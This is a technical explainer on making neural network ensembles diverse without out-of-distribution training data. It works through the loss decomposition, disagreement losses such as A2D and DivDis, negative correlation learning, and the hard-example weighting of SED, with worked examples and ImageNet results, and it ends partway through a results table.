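# Generating diversity in neural network ensembles without out-of-distribution data

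## What is ensemble diversity, and why have methods used out-of-distribution data to create it?

An ensemble combines the predictions of several models for the same task, usually by averaging them. A random forest, for example, combines many decision trees. An ensemble of neural networks tends to be more accurate than a single network, and the spread among the individual predictions gives some indication of how reliable the combined prediction is. Both benefits depend on diversity, which means that the networks in the ensemble, called its members, make different predictions and in particular different errors. Five identical members would take five times the computation of one network and make the same predictions.

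The ensemble members discussed here are mostly classifiers, which take an input, such as a photograph, and assign a probability to each class on a fixed list, such as "cow" and "camel". Training adjusts the numbers inside the network, called its weights, to lower a loss on labelled examples. The loss is usually cross-entropy, which for one example is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. This loss is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9, 0.69 when it is 0.5 and 2.30 when it is 0.1, so confident mistakes produce a large loss.

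The standard neural ensemble is the deep ensemble, which Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* as a simple way to get uncertainty estimates. They train several networks with the same architecture but different random initial weights, each on the whole training set in a different random order, and average the predicted probabilities. They recommend five networks by default. They also tried bagging, an older technique that trains each model on its own random resample of the training data, but it made the results worse. A resample drawn with replacement contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and deep networks generally do better with more data. The members of a deep ensemble therefore differ only in their random initial weights and the random order of their training examples. Even so,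 *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) describes deep ensembles as the gold standard, so they are the baseline for any method that adds diversity on purpose.

In-distribution (ID) data come from the same source as the training set. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from a different source. They may be pictures in another style, pictures of classes that the training set lacks, or pictures in which a familiar correlation, such as that between cows and grass, no longer holds. Some methods use OOD data during training to make the ensemble's members differ, and nearly all researchers use them afterwards as a test. "Without out-of-distribution data" refers only to training. For example, *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues, 2024) diversifies an ensemble using only the training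 photographs of ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.28 million labelled images, and then tests it on corrupted images and on photographs of classes outside ImageNet's list.

### Diversity as a difference between losses

The benefit of differing errors has an exact form, and it is easiest to derive for models that predict a number. Let M members make predictions f₁ to f_M with mean f̄, and let the true value be y. Each member's error splits into two parts:

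fᵢ − y = (fᵢ − f̄) + (f̄ − y)

Square both sides and average over the members. The cross term equals 2(f̄ − y) times the average of (fᵢ − f̄), and that average is zero because deviations from a mean cancel. Rearranging the rest gives

(f̄ − y)² = average of (fᵢ − y)² − average of (fᵢ − f̄)²

The left side is the ensemble's loss. The right side is the average loss of the members minus the diversity, which is the spread of their predictions around the mean prediction. Krogh and Vedelsby showed this in 1994, and *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) uses it as the starting point for a general theory.

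If the target is 10 and two ensemble members predict 8 and 13, their squared errors are 4 and 9, so the average member loss is 6.5. Each member lies 2.5 from the mean prediction of 10.5, so the diversity is 2.5², or 6.25. The ensemble's loss is 6.5 minus 6.25, or 0.25, which matches the direct calculation (10.5 − 10)². If the first member predicts 12 instead of 8, the squared errors are still 4 and 9, but both members err on the same side of the target. The diversity falls to 0.25, and the ensemble's loss rises to 6.25, which is 25 times higher even though the individual members are as accurate as before.

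For a given average member loss, more diversity lowers the ensemble's loss, but diversity can also rise together with the member loss. If the members predict 5 and 16, the diversity jumps to 30.25, but the average member loss rises to 30.5 and the ensemble's loss stays at 0.25. Wood and colleagues therefore object to the common aim of "maximising" diversity and treat it as one side of a trade-off. Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, found that networks trained directly on the ensemble's loss can behave this way, shifting their outputs in opposite directions so that the shifts cancel in the average and the measured diversity grows without improving the ensemble.

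For classifiers the same bookkeeping works, with a complication about how the ensemble combines its members. If it takes the geometric mean of the members' probabilities and rescales the result to sum to one, Wood and colleagues show that the diversity term is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions) from the ensemble's prediction to each member's. No label appears in it. Deep ensembles, however, take the ordinary average of the probabilities, and then the term becomes

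diversity = average of log( p̄(y) / pᵢ(y) )

where pᵢ(y) is the probability that member i gives to the correct class y and p̄(y) is the average of these. Suppose two members give the correct class 0.9 and 0.3. Their losses are 0.105 and 1.204, with an average of 0.655. The averaged probability is 0.6, with a loss of 0.511. The diversity is the gap, 0.144. It can never be negative, so under cross-entropy the averaged prediction is always at least as good as the average member. Jeffares and colleagues propose to define diversity in this way for losses in general, as average member loss minus ensemble loss, and the definition has the great advantage that diversity then counts only so far as it lowers the loss. Majority voting offers no such guarantee: when the score is simply right or wrong, the vote can do worse than the average member, and Wood and colleagues prove that no way of combining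 the members makes the effect of diversity independent of the labels.

### Measures of disagreement and uncertainty

The label-based definition ignores how members distribute probability among the wrong classes. If two members both give the correct class a probability of 0.6 and spread the remaining 0.4 over different wrong classes, their diversity under this definition is zero. The definition also needs labels, which are missing where uncertainty estimates matter most. Researchers therefore use label-free measures alongside it.

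The simplest measure is the disagreement rate of a pair of members, the share of inputs on which their top classes differ. It ignores confidence, so with two classes, members that give a class 51% and 49% disagree as much as members that give it 100% and 0%. Mutual information uses the whole predicted distribution. It is the entropy (a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is) of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members' own predictions. If two members each put all their probability on a different class, their average is an even split with an entropy of 0.69, and each member's entropy is zero, so the mutual information is 0.69. If both predict an even split, the average is the same but the mutual information is zero. In the first case the members contradict each other, which points to epistemic uncertainty, a lack of knowledge that more data could reduce.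 In the second they agree that the input is ambiguous, which points to aleatoric uncertainty, noise in the data itself. Gillis and Trappenberg caution that this distinction is a modelling convention, since the same variability can count as either kind depending on the choice of model.

Two other measures assess how useful the uncertainty estimates are. Calibration error is the gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. To compute it, researchers sort the test predictions into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin. If a network is right on 70% of the predictions it makes with 70% confidence, those predictions add no error. AUROC measures how well an uncertainty score separates OOD from ID inputs. It is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than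 a random ID input, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) measured most of these for a single network and a deep ensemble of the same design. They trained both on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested them on its test images, on heavily corrupted versions of those images (CIFAR-10C), and on photographs of house numbers (SVHN), which belong to none of the ten classes.

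| Test set | Measure | Single network | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 94.1% | 95.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Calibration error | 0.034 | 0.007 |
| CIFAR-10C | Accuracy | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| CIFAR-10C | Calibration error | 0.323 | 0.206 |
| SVHN against CIFAR-10 | AUROC | 0.893 | 0.924 |

The ensemble's mutual information rose from 0.037 on ordinary test images to 0.176 on corrupted ones and 0.277 on house numbers, so its members diverged more as the inputs moved away from the training data. The ensemble improved accuracy slightly and calibration substantially. But its confidence and accuracy on corrupted images still differ by about 20 points, so better diversity could help a lot if insufficient diversity is causing that gap.

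### Why random starts may not produce different solutions

Many different predictors can usually fit the same training set. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many predictors that perform equally well on held-out in-distribution (ID) data. They found underspecification in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records. Networks that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed scored similarly on ordinary test data but behaved differently on tests closer to real use.

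This often happens because several cues in the input predict the label equally well. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, give a medical example. In one collection of chest X-rays, many images of patients with a collapsed lung also show the thin drain that doctors insert to treat it. A classifier can score well by detecting the drain, but then fail on untreated patients, who are the ones who need a diagnosis. Their simpler example is a training set in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier that recognises the animals and one that recognises the backgrounds both reach perfect accuracy on this set, so the labels give no reason to prefer either.

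An ideal ensemble would contain both. Training networks from different random starts does not reliably produce such an ensemble, because networks trained by gradient descent all tend towards the simplest cue that works. Experiments in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) show an extreme case. The data had one simple but noisy feature, separable by a single straight cut, and more complicated features that predicted the label better. Every independently trained network relied only on the simple feature and misclassified the same examples, so the ensemble was no better than one network. On a second dataset, with several equally simple features, ensembles did help.

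That contrast also explains how the result is consistent with the seed effects that D'Amour and colleagues report. Chance can determine which cue a network learns when several are about equally easy. But it rarely leads a network to learn a hard cue instead of an easy one, and the animal may be a harder cue than the grass.

### Forcing disagreement on unlabelled inputs

A term in the training loss can make ensemble members rely on different cues when chance does not. In 2022 two groups independently proposed a term that uses a second, unlabelled set of inputs in which the cues point to different answers, such as a picture of a cow on sand. The animal classifier and the background classifier agree on every training image but disagree on that one, so a penalty for agreeing on it should push one member towards each cue.

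Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, named their version D-BAT, for Diversity-By-disAgreement Training. Later work, including that of Rubinstein and colleagues, calls it A2D. It trains the first model in the ordinary way. It then trains a second model on the same labelled data with an additional disagreement loss on the unlabelled OOD inputs, and repeats the step for any further members. (Training both models at once proved unstable.) For one OOD input, take the first model's top class, and let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that the two models give to that class. The loss for the pair is

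A2D = −log( p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁) )

The expression inside the logarithm is the probability that exactly one of the two models would pick the class if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. If both models give the class 0.95, the expression is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, and the loss is about 2.35. If the second model gives it only 0.05, the expression is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, and the loss falls to about 0.10. The second model can lower the loss by shifting probability from the first model's choice to any other class.

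Pagliardini and colleagues prove that this recovers the cue the first model missed in a toy problem with two cues, colour and shape. Both cues match the label perfectly in the training data, and the first model has learned colour. On OOD inputs where the cues conflict, a second model can contradict the first and still fit the training labels by following shape. The proof relies on the OOD data containing combinations of cues that the training data lack.

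Experiments with D-BAT support this when the cues are controlled. On handwritten digits in which each digit has its own colour, an ordinary network scored 12.3% once the colours became random, close to the 10% expected from guessing. The better of two D-BAT models scored 90.2%. On tumour images from a hospital outside the training set, D-BAT raised accuracy from 80.3% to 93.1% with unlabelled images from that hospital, and to 88.8% with unlabelled images from a different one. On Office-Home, a set of everyday objects in several visual styles, the gain for a single model was within the noise. D-BAT also reduced overconfidence. On images from unfamiliar classes, deep ensembles often gave their top class a probability above 0.9, while most of the D-BAT ensemble's top probabilities were below 0.7. Its ordinary accuracy was slightly lower, at 91.2% against 92%.

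DivDis, the method of Lee and colleagues, uses one network with a shared body and several output layers, or heads, which act as the ensemble members. Each head fits the labelled data. On unlabelled data from the target setting, the training loss penalises the mutual information between the predictions of each pair of heads. Unlike in the uncertainty measure above, mutual information here measures how well one head's answer predicts another's across many inputs. Lee and colleagues chose statistical independence over outright opposition because a head that always gives the reverse of another head's answer still relies on the same cue. A further term in the loss keeps each head's overall mix of predicted classes close to an expected mix, so that no head can differ from the others simply by predicting one class for every input.

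DivDis then selects one head, using labels for a few target inputs (16 by default) on which the heads disagree most. It was tested on a bird dataset in which land birds always appear over land and water birds over water. On the worst combination of bird and background, a plain two-member ensemble reached 34.8% accuracy and DivDis reached 82.4%. Applying the same selection step to the plain ensemble, whose two members were nearly identical, gave only 36.0%, so the gain came from the diversification and not from the extra labels.

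### How much depends on the choice of unlabelled data

These gains are large, but the researchers had suitable unlabelled data. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of less suitable data in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*. They describe an unlabelled set by its spurious ratio, the share of inputs on which the misleading cue points to the correct class. At a ratio of 1 the cue is always right, at 0.5 it is uninformative in a two-class task, and at 0 it is always wrong.

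One of their tests used images that join a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or a truck. In training, 0 always came with a car and 1 with a truck. The vehicle was the true label and the digit was the easy, misleading cue. D-BAT did best at a ratio of 0 and DivDis at 0.5, and each lost up to 30 percentage points of accuracy at other ratios, because their training losses reward different things. D-BAT rewards classifiers for contradicting each other. At a ratio of 0, a correct vehicle classifier contradicts the digit classifier on every unlabelled image, but at 0.5 it does so on only half of them, and D-BAT penalises it on the other half. DivDis rewards classifiers for being independent. The vehicle classifier is independent of the digit classifier at 0.5, but at 0 the two always give opposite answers, so DivDis penalises the correct one. Adjusting the strength of the disagreement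 loss or the number of members did not recover the lost accuracy.

The spurious ratio is hard to compute in practice because it requires the true labels of the unlabelled data and knowledge of which cue is misleading, and someone who had both would have little need for the method.

The choice of network matters too. Benoit and colleagues found that moving from the best to the second-best combination of architecture and pretraining lowered performance by up to 20 points, and no combination was best on both of the datasets they compared. The best network also depends on the unlabelled data. With the training data fixed, they built one unlabelled set on which D-BAT reached 89.2% with a simple fully connected network and 56.7% with a ResNet18, a common image network. On another unlabelled set, the fully connected network reached 55.4% and the ResNet18 77.0%. Adding ensemble members did not make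 up for a poor choice of network. On the bird dataset, D-BAT with the second-best network scored 57.1% with either two or five members.

They add a theoretical argument that I find the most telling part of the paper's case, though it concerns worst cases.

For a two-class test set of n OOD inputs, they prove that 2n − 1 classifiers can exist that all fit the training data, disagree with one another on at least half of the OOD inputs, and are no more accurate than chance on those inputs. Two members are enough in practice only because the networks' inductive biases lead to sensible second solutions. The accuracy figures are also optimistic because they are for the best member, which someone would have to pick afterwards.

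Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that training for disagreement can also fail when OOD inputs are easy to tell apart from training inputs. The second model can then learn to detect the OOD inputs and change its answer on them, which satisfies the disagreement loss without using any new cue. For large, varied datasets, suitable OOD inputs may not exist. Rubinstein and colleagues point out that it is unclear even how to define data whose correlations differ clearly from those of ImageNet.

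### The conflict on labelled training data

Applying the disagreement loss to the training examples instead of an OOD set leaves little room for diversity, because every member must also fit the training labels. Lee and colleagues observe that any two functions with near-zero loss on the training distribution make nearly identical predictions there, almost by definition. The loss decomposition leads to the same conclusion. If every member gives the correct class a probability close to 1, the ratio p̄(y) / pᵢ(y) is close to 1 and the diversity is close to zero.

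Applying a disagreement loss to labeled training examples can make an ensemble member less confident in the correct class without teaching it another cue for that class. Suppose the first member assigns probability 0.95 to the correct class of a training example. If the second member does the same, its cross-entropy is 0.05 and the A2D loss is 2.35, a total of about 2.41. If it instead assigns that class 0.05, the A2D loss falls to 0.10 but its cross-entropy rises to 3.00, a total of about 3.10. With the first member fixed and equal weight on the two terms, the total is lowest, at about 1.38, when the second member assigns the correct class roughly 0.53.

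An unlabelled OOD input avoids this conflict because it has no label pushing the members toward the same prediction. Without such inputs, a method has to encourage disagreement where it reduces accuracy less. One option, which Rubinstein and colleagues use, is to do so on the training examples that the ensemble still gets wrong.

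## How can models be made to disagree on their hardest training examples?

Negative correlation learning, an older technique for ensembles that predict numbers, rewards disagreement on every training example. Liu and Yao (1999), in *Ensemble learning via negative correlation*, train all the networks at the same time and add a term to each one's squared error that falls as its prediction moves away from the ensemble's mean. In the notation used earlier, the gradient for member i's prediction is

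(fᵢ − y) − λ(fᵢ − f̄)

and training moves the prediction in the opposite direction. The number λ sets how strongly the method rewards disagreement.

In the earlier example, the target is 10 and two members predict 8 and 13, with a mean of 10.5. At λ = 0 the gradients are −2 and 3, so the first member moves up and the second moves down, each towards the target. At λ = 0.5 the gradients shrink to −0.75 and 1.75. At λ = 1 both equal 0.5, so both members move down. This brings the mean closer to 10 but moves the first member, whose prediction was already too low, further from it.

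Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo (2005), in *Managing Diversity in Regression Ensembles*, explain these numbers. At λ = 0 the members are trained independently, and at λ = 1 the gradient is proportional to that of the whole ensemble's squared error, as if the members were parts of one large network. They also found that the original derivation treats the mean as a constant in one step but not in the next, a mistake that happened to supply the terms that make the method work.

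The same gradient shows how disagreement conflicts with fitting the labels. If the networks are flexible enough to move their predictions on one example freely, the mean's error shrinks at a steady rate, and each member's distance from the mean shrinks at 1 − λ times that rate. At λ = 0.9, disagreement shrinks ten times more slowly than the error but still goes to zero, because training settles only when every member predicts the label exactly. At λ = 1, the distances stay constant, and training no longer pushes any member to be accurate by itself. Above 1, the distances grow without limit. In experiments by Brown and colleagues, test error fell as they raised the penalty, up to a threshold close to λ = 1 for larger ensembles, and then rose rapidly as the networks' weights diverged.

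Negative correlation learning did help when the networks were too small to fit the data individually. On a task of predicting a chemical property of drug-like compounds, an ensemble of 12 networks with six hidden units each had a test error of 0.587, compared with 0.769 under independent training. The gain shrank as Brown and colleagues made the networks larger, and on a dataset of Boston house prices, bagging and boosting both did better. Reeve and Brown (2018), in *Diversity and degrees of freedom in regression ensembles*, describe diversity as inverse regularisation because it increases the capacity to fit the data, while regularisation restricts it. The extra capacity can help small networks but harm larger ones. *Regularized negative correlation learning for neural network ensembles* attributes the method's tendency to fit noise to how it trains at λ = 1, where it minimises the ensemble's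 training error without any regularisation.

The conflict is starker for classifiers. In *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models*, Ross, Pan and colleagues (2019) trained pairs of networks on two-dimensional toy data with gaps, where two classifiers could agree on every training point and disagree completely in the gaps. At low λ, negative correlation learning produced two identical classifiers. At λ of 2 or more, one of them fell to random guessing. They had to search between 1 and 2 for a value that kept both classifiers at least 90% accurate, and even then the decision boundaries differed only among the training points, not in the gaps.

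Models can therefore disagree only on training examples where some error remains, usually a small share of the training set for a modern image network.

### Weighting disagreement by difficulty

Scalable Ensemble Diversification (SED), the method of Rubinstein and colleagues, keeps the A2D loss but applies it to labelled training examples, and multiplies it by an example weight that is larger for harder ones. They wanted a weight that picks out examples the ensemble gets wrong, and that stays small until the ensemble is good enough for its mistakes to mean something. For example n in a batch (the small group of examples that the networks process in one training step), the weight is

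αₙ = ℓₙ / L̄²

where ℓₙ is the ensemble's cross-entropy on the example and L̄ is the mean of that loss over the batch. To get the ensemble's prediction, SED averages the members' logits, the raw scores that a classifier converts into probabilities. This is the same as taking the rescaled geometric mean of their probabilities.

Dividing by L̄ once gives the example's difficulty relative to its batch, and dividing again sets the overall strength. Late in training, a batch of four might have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 1.6. The mean is 0.5 and its square is 0.25, so the weights are 0.4, 0.4, 0.8 and 6.4. The last example accounts for 80% of the loss and gets 80% of the weight. Early in training, the losses might be 3, 4, 4 and 5. Their mean is 4 and its square is 16, so the weights range only from 0.19 to 0.31, with a mean of 0.25.

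The mean weight is always the inverse of the mean loss, because averaging αₙ over the batch gives L̄ / L̄², or 1 / L̄. That is 0.25 for the early batch and 2 for the late one. A classifier that guesses uniformly among ImageNet's 1,000 classes has a loss of 6.9, so its mean weight would be 0.14. The weight on disagreement therefore starts small and grows as the ensemble improves.

It also keeps getting stronger after the ensemble has little left to learn. If every loss in the late batch falls by a factor of 100, every weight rises by a factor of 100, to 40, 40, 80 and 640. An image whose correct class already has a probability of 0.999 then has a weight of 40, six times the hardest image's weight before the losses fell. The formula has no cap. Difficulty in SED is also relative, so every batch has a hardest example even when the ensemble classifies all of them correctly.

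### The full objective

The training objective adds the weighted disagreement to the ordinary label loss:

L = average over n and i of [ −log pᵢ(yₙ) ] + λ / (N·M·(M − 1)) × sum over n and pairs i < j of [ αₙ · A2D(pᵢ, pⱼ) ]

Here N is the number of examples, M is the number of members, and λ again sets the strength of disagreement. Rubinstein and colleagues tried values of λ from 0 to 5. Since M(M − 1) is twice the number of pairs, the second term is λ/2 times the average weighted A2D loss. All members train together, whereas the original version of A2D trains them one after another.

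SED treats each weight αₙ as a constant when it computes gradients (stop-gradient). Otherwise, training could shrink the second term by lowering the weights instead of increasing disagreement. Suppose that λ is 2, the mean loss is 0.5 and the A2D loss is 0.87 on every example. The second term is then 0.87 / 0.5 = 1.74. If the ensemble gets worse and all its losses double, the label loss rises by 0.5, but the weights halve and the second term falls by 0.87. The objective would improve because the predictions got worse.

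A single hard example shows what the two terms do. Suppose a photograph is labelled "sea lion" and two members both give "otter" a probability of 0.7, "sea lion" 0.2 and other classes 0.1. The ensemble's loss is 1.6, the same as for the last image in the late batch, so the example weight is 6.4. The table compares this starting point with two alternatives, in which one or both members swap the probabilities of "otter" and "sea lion". It holds the weight at 6.4, as SED does within a training step.

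| Members' top classes | Mean label loss | A2D loss | Total at λ = 0.1 | Total at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Otter, otter | 1.61 | 0.87 | 1.89 | 4.39 |
| Otter, sea lion | 0.98 | 0.48 | 1.14 | 2.51 |
| Sea lion, sea lion | 0.36 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 3.13 |

When one member switches from "otter" to "sea lion", both its label loss and the A2D loss fall. If the second member switches too, the label loss falls further, but the A2D loss rises back to where it began. At λ = 0.1 the objective is lowest when both members are right, but at λ = 1 it is lowest when one of them stays wrong. The turning point is at about λ = 0.5. For an image with the same probabilities but a weight of 0.4, it would be at about λ = 8, so the weighting makes it much easier for members to keep disagreeing on hard examples than on easy ones.

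Only the label loss favours "sea lion", however: the A2D loss would fall just as far if the second member switched to "teapot".

Even with the weighting, the A2D loss still affects easy examples. When two members both give the correct class a probability p, the label loss pushes that class's logit up with a force of 1 − p. The A2D loss pushes it down with a force of (2p − 1)/2, multiplied by λ and the example weight. For the easiest images in the late batch, p is about 0.905 and the weight is 0.4, so the upward push is 0.095 and the downward push is 0.16 times λ. When λ is above 0.6, the objective therefore lowers the members' fairly high confidence in the correct answer.

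As p approaches 1, the label loss's upward push on it vanishes, while the disagreement term's downward push approaches one half, even before SED multiplies it by a growing weight. If all members give every correct class in a batch the same high probability, the two pushes balance when 1 − p is roughly the square root of λ/2, or about 0.07 for λ = 0.01. At higher p, the disagreement term is stronger. Training loss therefore cannot approach zero while the members agree, which also keeps the networks' weights from growing without limit.

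### Reducing the cost

Comparing every pair of members soon becomes slow as the ensemble grows, since 5 members form 10 pairs and 50 members form 1,225. SED instead draws one pair at random for each batch and computes the A2D loss only for that pair. On average, this gives the same gradient as using all pairs, but with more noise. For five members, it cut the time for one pass through ImageNet from 585 seconds to 53.

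Training slowed as members were added, although Rubinstein and colleagues describe the computation needed for training as constant in the number of members. With one pair per batch, a pass took 53 seconds for 5 members and 2,189 seconds for 50. Part of the reason may be that the example weight depends on every member's prediction, whichever pair SED draws. Random pairing still made the larger ensemble possible, since they could not train 50 members on all pairs on their graphics cards, which had 12 gigabytes of memory.

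The members outside the pair probably skip the label loss on that batch too. The paper's description of the method applies the random draw only to the disagreement term, which would leave every member learning from every batch, but two other remarks in the paper imply the opposite. Rubinstein and colleagues report that random pairing sometimes creates diversity without a disagreement term, which could not happen if the draw affected only that term. They also base their claim of constant computation on training for a fixed number of passes, which makes sense only if each batch updates just two members.

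In that case, each member of a 5-member ensemble trains on a random 40% of the batches, and each member of a 50-member ensemble on 4%. A member of the larger ensemble would train on only about a third of ImageNet's images over the ten passes that Rubinstein and colleagues used. The members would then differ partly because they had trained on different data, as in bagging, so a comparison with a deep ensemble would not isolate the effect of the disagreement loss.

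The other large reduction in computation comes from freezing most of the network. Every member uses the same backbone, DeiT-3B, an image network already trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection of photographs. SED trains only the last two layers separately for each member. Training one layer would take even less computation, but with a single linear layer the cross-entropy is convex, so it has no separate minima for different members to reach. Rubinstein and colleagues suggest this is why ensembles with one trained layer were slightly worse at detecting OOD images.

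A frozen backbone also limits the kind of diversity that SED can create. The members can combine the backbone's features in different ways, but they cannot learn a cue that those features leave out. If the backbone represents both the cow and the grass, one member can rely on the cow and another on the grass. But disagreement in the last two layers cannot produce a classifier that recognises cows if the backbone represents only the grass.

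### Choosing the hard examples once

A simpler design picks the hard examples before training and keeps the set fixed. Rubinstein and colleagues tested one as a comparison. They ran the pretrained DeiT-3B on ImageNet's training images and selected the 18,002 (1.4%) on which its confidence was below 0.2. They then trained the ensemble with the A2D loss on the selected images and the label loss on the rest.

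This removes the conflict in the sea lion example, because no image contributes to both losses. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) separates the losses the same way but uses blurred images instead of hard ones. The drawbacks are that the ensemble never learns from the labels of the selected images, and that someone has to choose the threshold. A fixed set also cannot adapt as the ensemble improves.

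The two-stage ensemble was about as accurate as the SED ensemble but worse at detecting OOD images. Rubinstein and colleagues think the threshold may have selected a poor set of examples. The comparison cannot confirm this because the two designs differ in when they choose the examples, whether the choice is all-or-nothing, and whether the hard examples keep their labels.

Low confidence also differs from high loss. Suppose a photograph of a sea lion is mislabeled "otter", and the network assigns a probability of 0.95 to "sea lion" and 0.02 to "otter". The loss is 3.9, so SED gives the image a very large weight. But the network's confidence, usually defined as the top class's probability, is 0.95, so the two-stage method leaves the image out of the disagreement set.

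### What makes an example hard

In slides on the method, Rubinstein and colleagues list three kinds of images on which models tend to disagree: those that contain several labelled things, those whose classes overlap because one is a subtype of another, and those that are easy to confuse. The trained ensemble's results on ImageNet-R, a test set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, fit this list. The images its members disagreed on most included a cowboy hat that some classified as a comic book, a sea lion that some classified as an otter, and a Weimaraner that some classified as a vizsla, another breed of hunting dog. Its members agreed most on images of pomegranates, a zebra and a hummingbird.

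Many such images have more than one defensible label. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) points to CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs each labeled by many people, who nearly agree on some images and disagree substantially on others. Most datasets keep only one label per image. If half of the annotators see a cat and half see a dog, the best prediction gives each label a probability of 0.5, and its loss is 0.69 whichever label the dataset kept. More training cannot lower that loss, so the image always has a high weight in a batch of otherwise easy images.

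Pushing members apart on such an image makes the uncertainty estimate worse. If two members both predict an even split, their mutual information is zero, which is correct here. Once λ times the example weight exceeds about 2, the objective is lower if one member gives "cat" 0.9 and the other gives "dog" 0.9. The averaged prediction is still an even split, but the mutual information rises to 0.37, so it wrongly appears that more data would resolve the ambiguity.

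Mislabelled images are even worse candidates for disagreement. In the example of the sea lion labelled "otter", both members correctly predict "sea lion", but the A2D loss pushes one of them away from that answer. Boosting has a similar weakness because it also gives more weight to high-loss examples, though it does so to make the next model fit them.

Rare training examples could take the place of OOD data. If a training set contains thousands of cows on grass and a handful on sand, a model that classifies by background gets the cows on sand wrong. Their loss is high, so SED gives them a large weight, and one ensemble member can lower both the label loss and the A2D loss by using the animal instead of the background.

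This approach depends on the training set containing exceptions, images where the misleading cue does not match the label. When the cue matches the label on every training image, as colour does in the digit experiment with D-BAT, no training image separates the two cues. Some images still have a higher loss than others, perhaps because of blur or untidy handwriting, and SED makes the members disagree on those, but nothing about those images favours shape over colour. The proof for D-BAT relies on new combinations of cues, which reweighting the training data cannot supply.

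In toy experiments by Ross and colleagues, negative correlation learning moved the decision boundaries among the training points but not in the gaps in the data. This raises a related doubt about SED, which also applies its disagreement loss only to training inputs. Its members' differences may well carry over to unfamiliar images, because the members share features that respond to both training and unfamiliar images, but Rubinstein and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory of when the method should help.

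## What happened when hard-example disagreement was tested?

The case for SED therefore rests on experiments, and all the published ones come from a paper that Rubinstein and colleagues posted in September 2024. On ImageNet, they trained ensembles of 5 or 50 members on the frozen DeiT-3B backbone. They give no error bars for accuracy, so small differences may be noise.

The simplest baseline is a single model. The second is a deep ensemble whose members share the frozen backbone and differ only in the random seeds for the last two layers. A variant of this ensemble gives the members different hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate). The remaining baselines are A2D and DivDis, which train ensemble members to disagree on unlabelled images from ImageNet-R. ImageNet-R is also one of the test sets, so A2D and DivDis, unlike SED, use some test images during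 training.

The accuracy tests use ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and three OOD sets. ImageNet-A has 7,500 natural photographs that its creators picked because a common type of network gets them wrong. ImageNet-R has 30,000 drawings, sculptures and other renditions. ImageNet-C applies artificial corruptions to photographs at five strengths, and Rubinstein and colleagues report results for the weakest and strongest.

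### Accuracy on unfamiliar images

The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of the members' averaged logits.

| Method | Members | Ordinary | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | Weak corruption | Strong corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1 | 85.4 | 37.9 | 44.7 | 75.6 | 38.5 |
| Deep ensemble | 5 | 85.4 | 39.9 | 46.3 | 75.7 | 38.6 |
| Varied hyperparameters | 5 | 85.4 | 39.9 | 46.5 | 76.0 | 39.0 |
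| DivDis | 5 | 85.1 | 36.3 | 41.8 | 77.2 | 40.2 |
| A2D | 5 | 85.1 | 37.8 | 45.2 | 77.2 | 40.3 |
| SED | 5 | 85.3 | 43.0 | 48.7 | 77.3 | 40.7 |
| Deep ensemble | 50 | 85.5 | 38.8 | 45.8 | 75.6 | 38.5 |
| Varied hyperparameters | 50 | 85.5 | 42.5 | 48.5 | 76.0 | 39.0 |
| SED | 50 | 83.6 | 50.6 | 53.8 | 75.8 | 39.3 |

With five members, SED beat the ensemble with varied hyperparameters by 3.1 points on ImageNet-A and 2.2 on ImageNet-R, and did almost as well on ordinary images. Some of these gains may be noise. The deep ensemble scored a point lower on ImageNet-A with 50 members than with 5, although adding members of the same kind should not lower the score on average. SED's five-member score on that set is 43.0% in the main results and 42.4% in the appendix. The gains are still larger than these differences.

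The 50-member SED ensemble gained much more on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, but its accuracy on ordinary images fell to 83.6% (83.7% in the appendix), compared with 85.4% for a single model. It scored 8.1 points higher on ImageNet-A than a 50-member ensemble with varied hyperparameters, but 1.9 points lower on ordinary images, so it makes fewer errors overall only if at least 19% of the images resemble ImageNet-A.

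Rubinstein and colleagues expected diversity to help by giving the ensemble hypotheses that avoid the obvious misleading cues. If so, at least one member should do well on unfamiliar images by itself. To check this, they used the test labels to pick the best member for each test set, which they call oracle selection. They also averaged the members' weights instead of their predictions, producing a single network called a uniform soup, or model soup. Each cell below gives accuracy on ImageNet-A, then ImageNet-R.

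| Method | Members | Best member | Averaged predictions | Averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 5 | 37.9 / 44.9 | 39.9 / 46.3 | 36.7 / 44.6 |
| Varied hyperparameters | 5 | 38.5 / 45.4 | 39.9 / 46.5 | 35.3 / 44.1 |
| DivDis | 5 | 35.8 / 40.8 | 36.3 / 41.8 | 40.7 / 42.5 |
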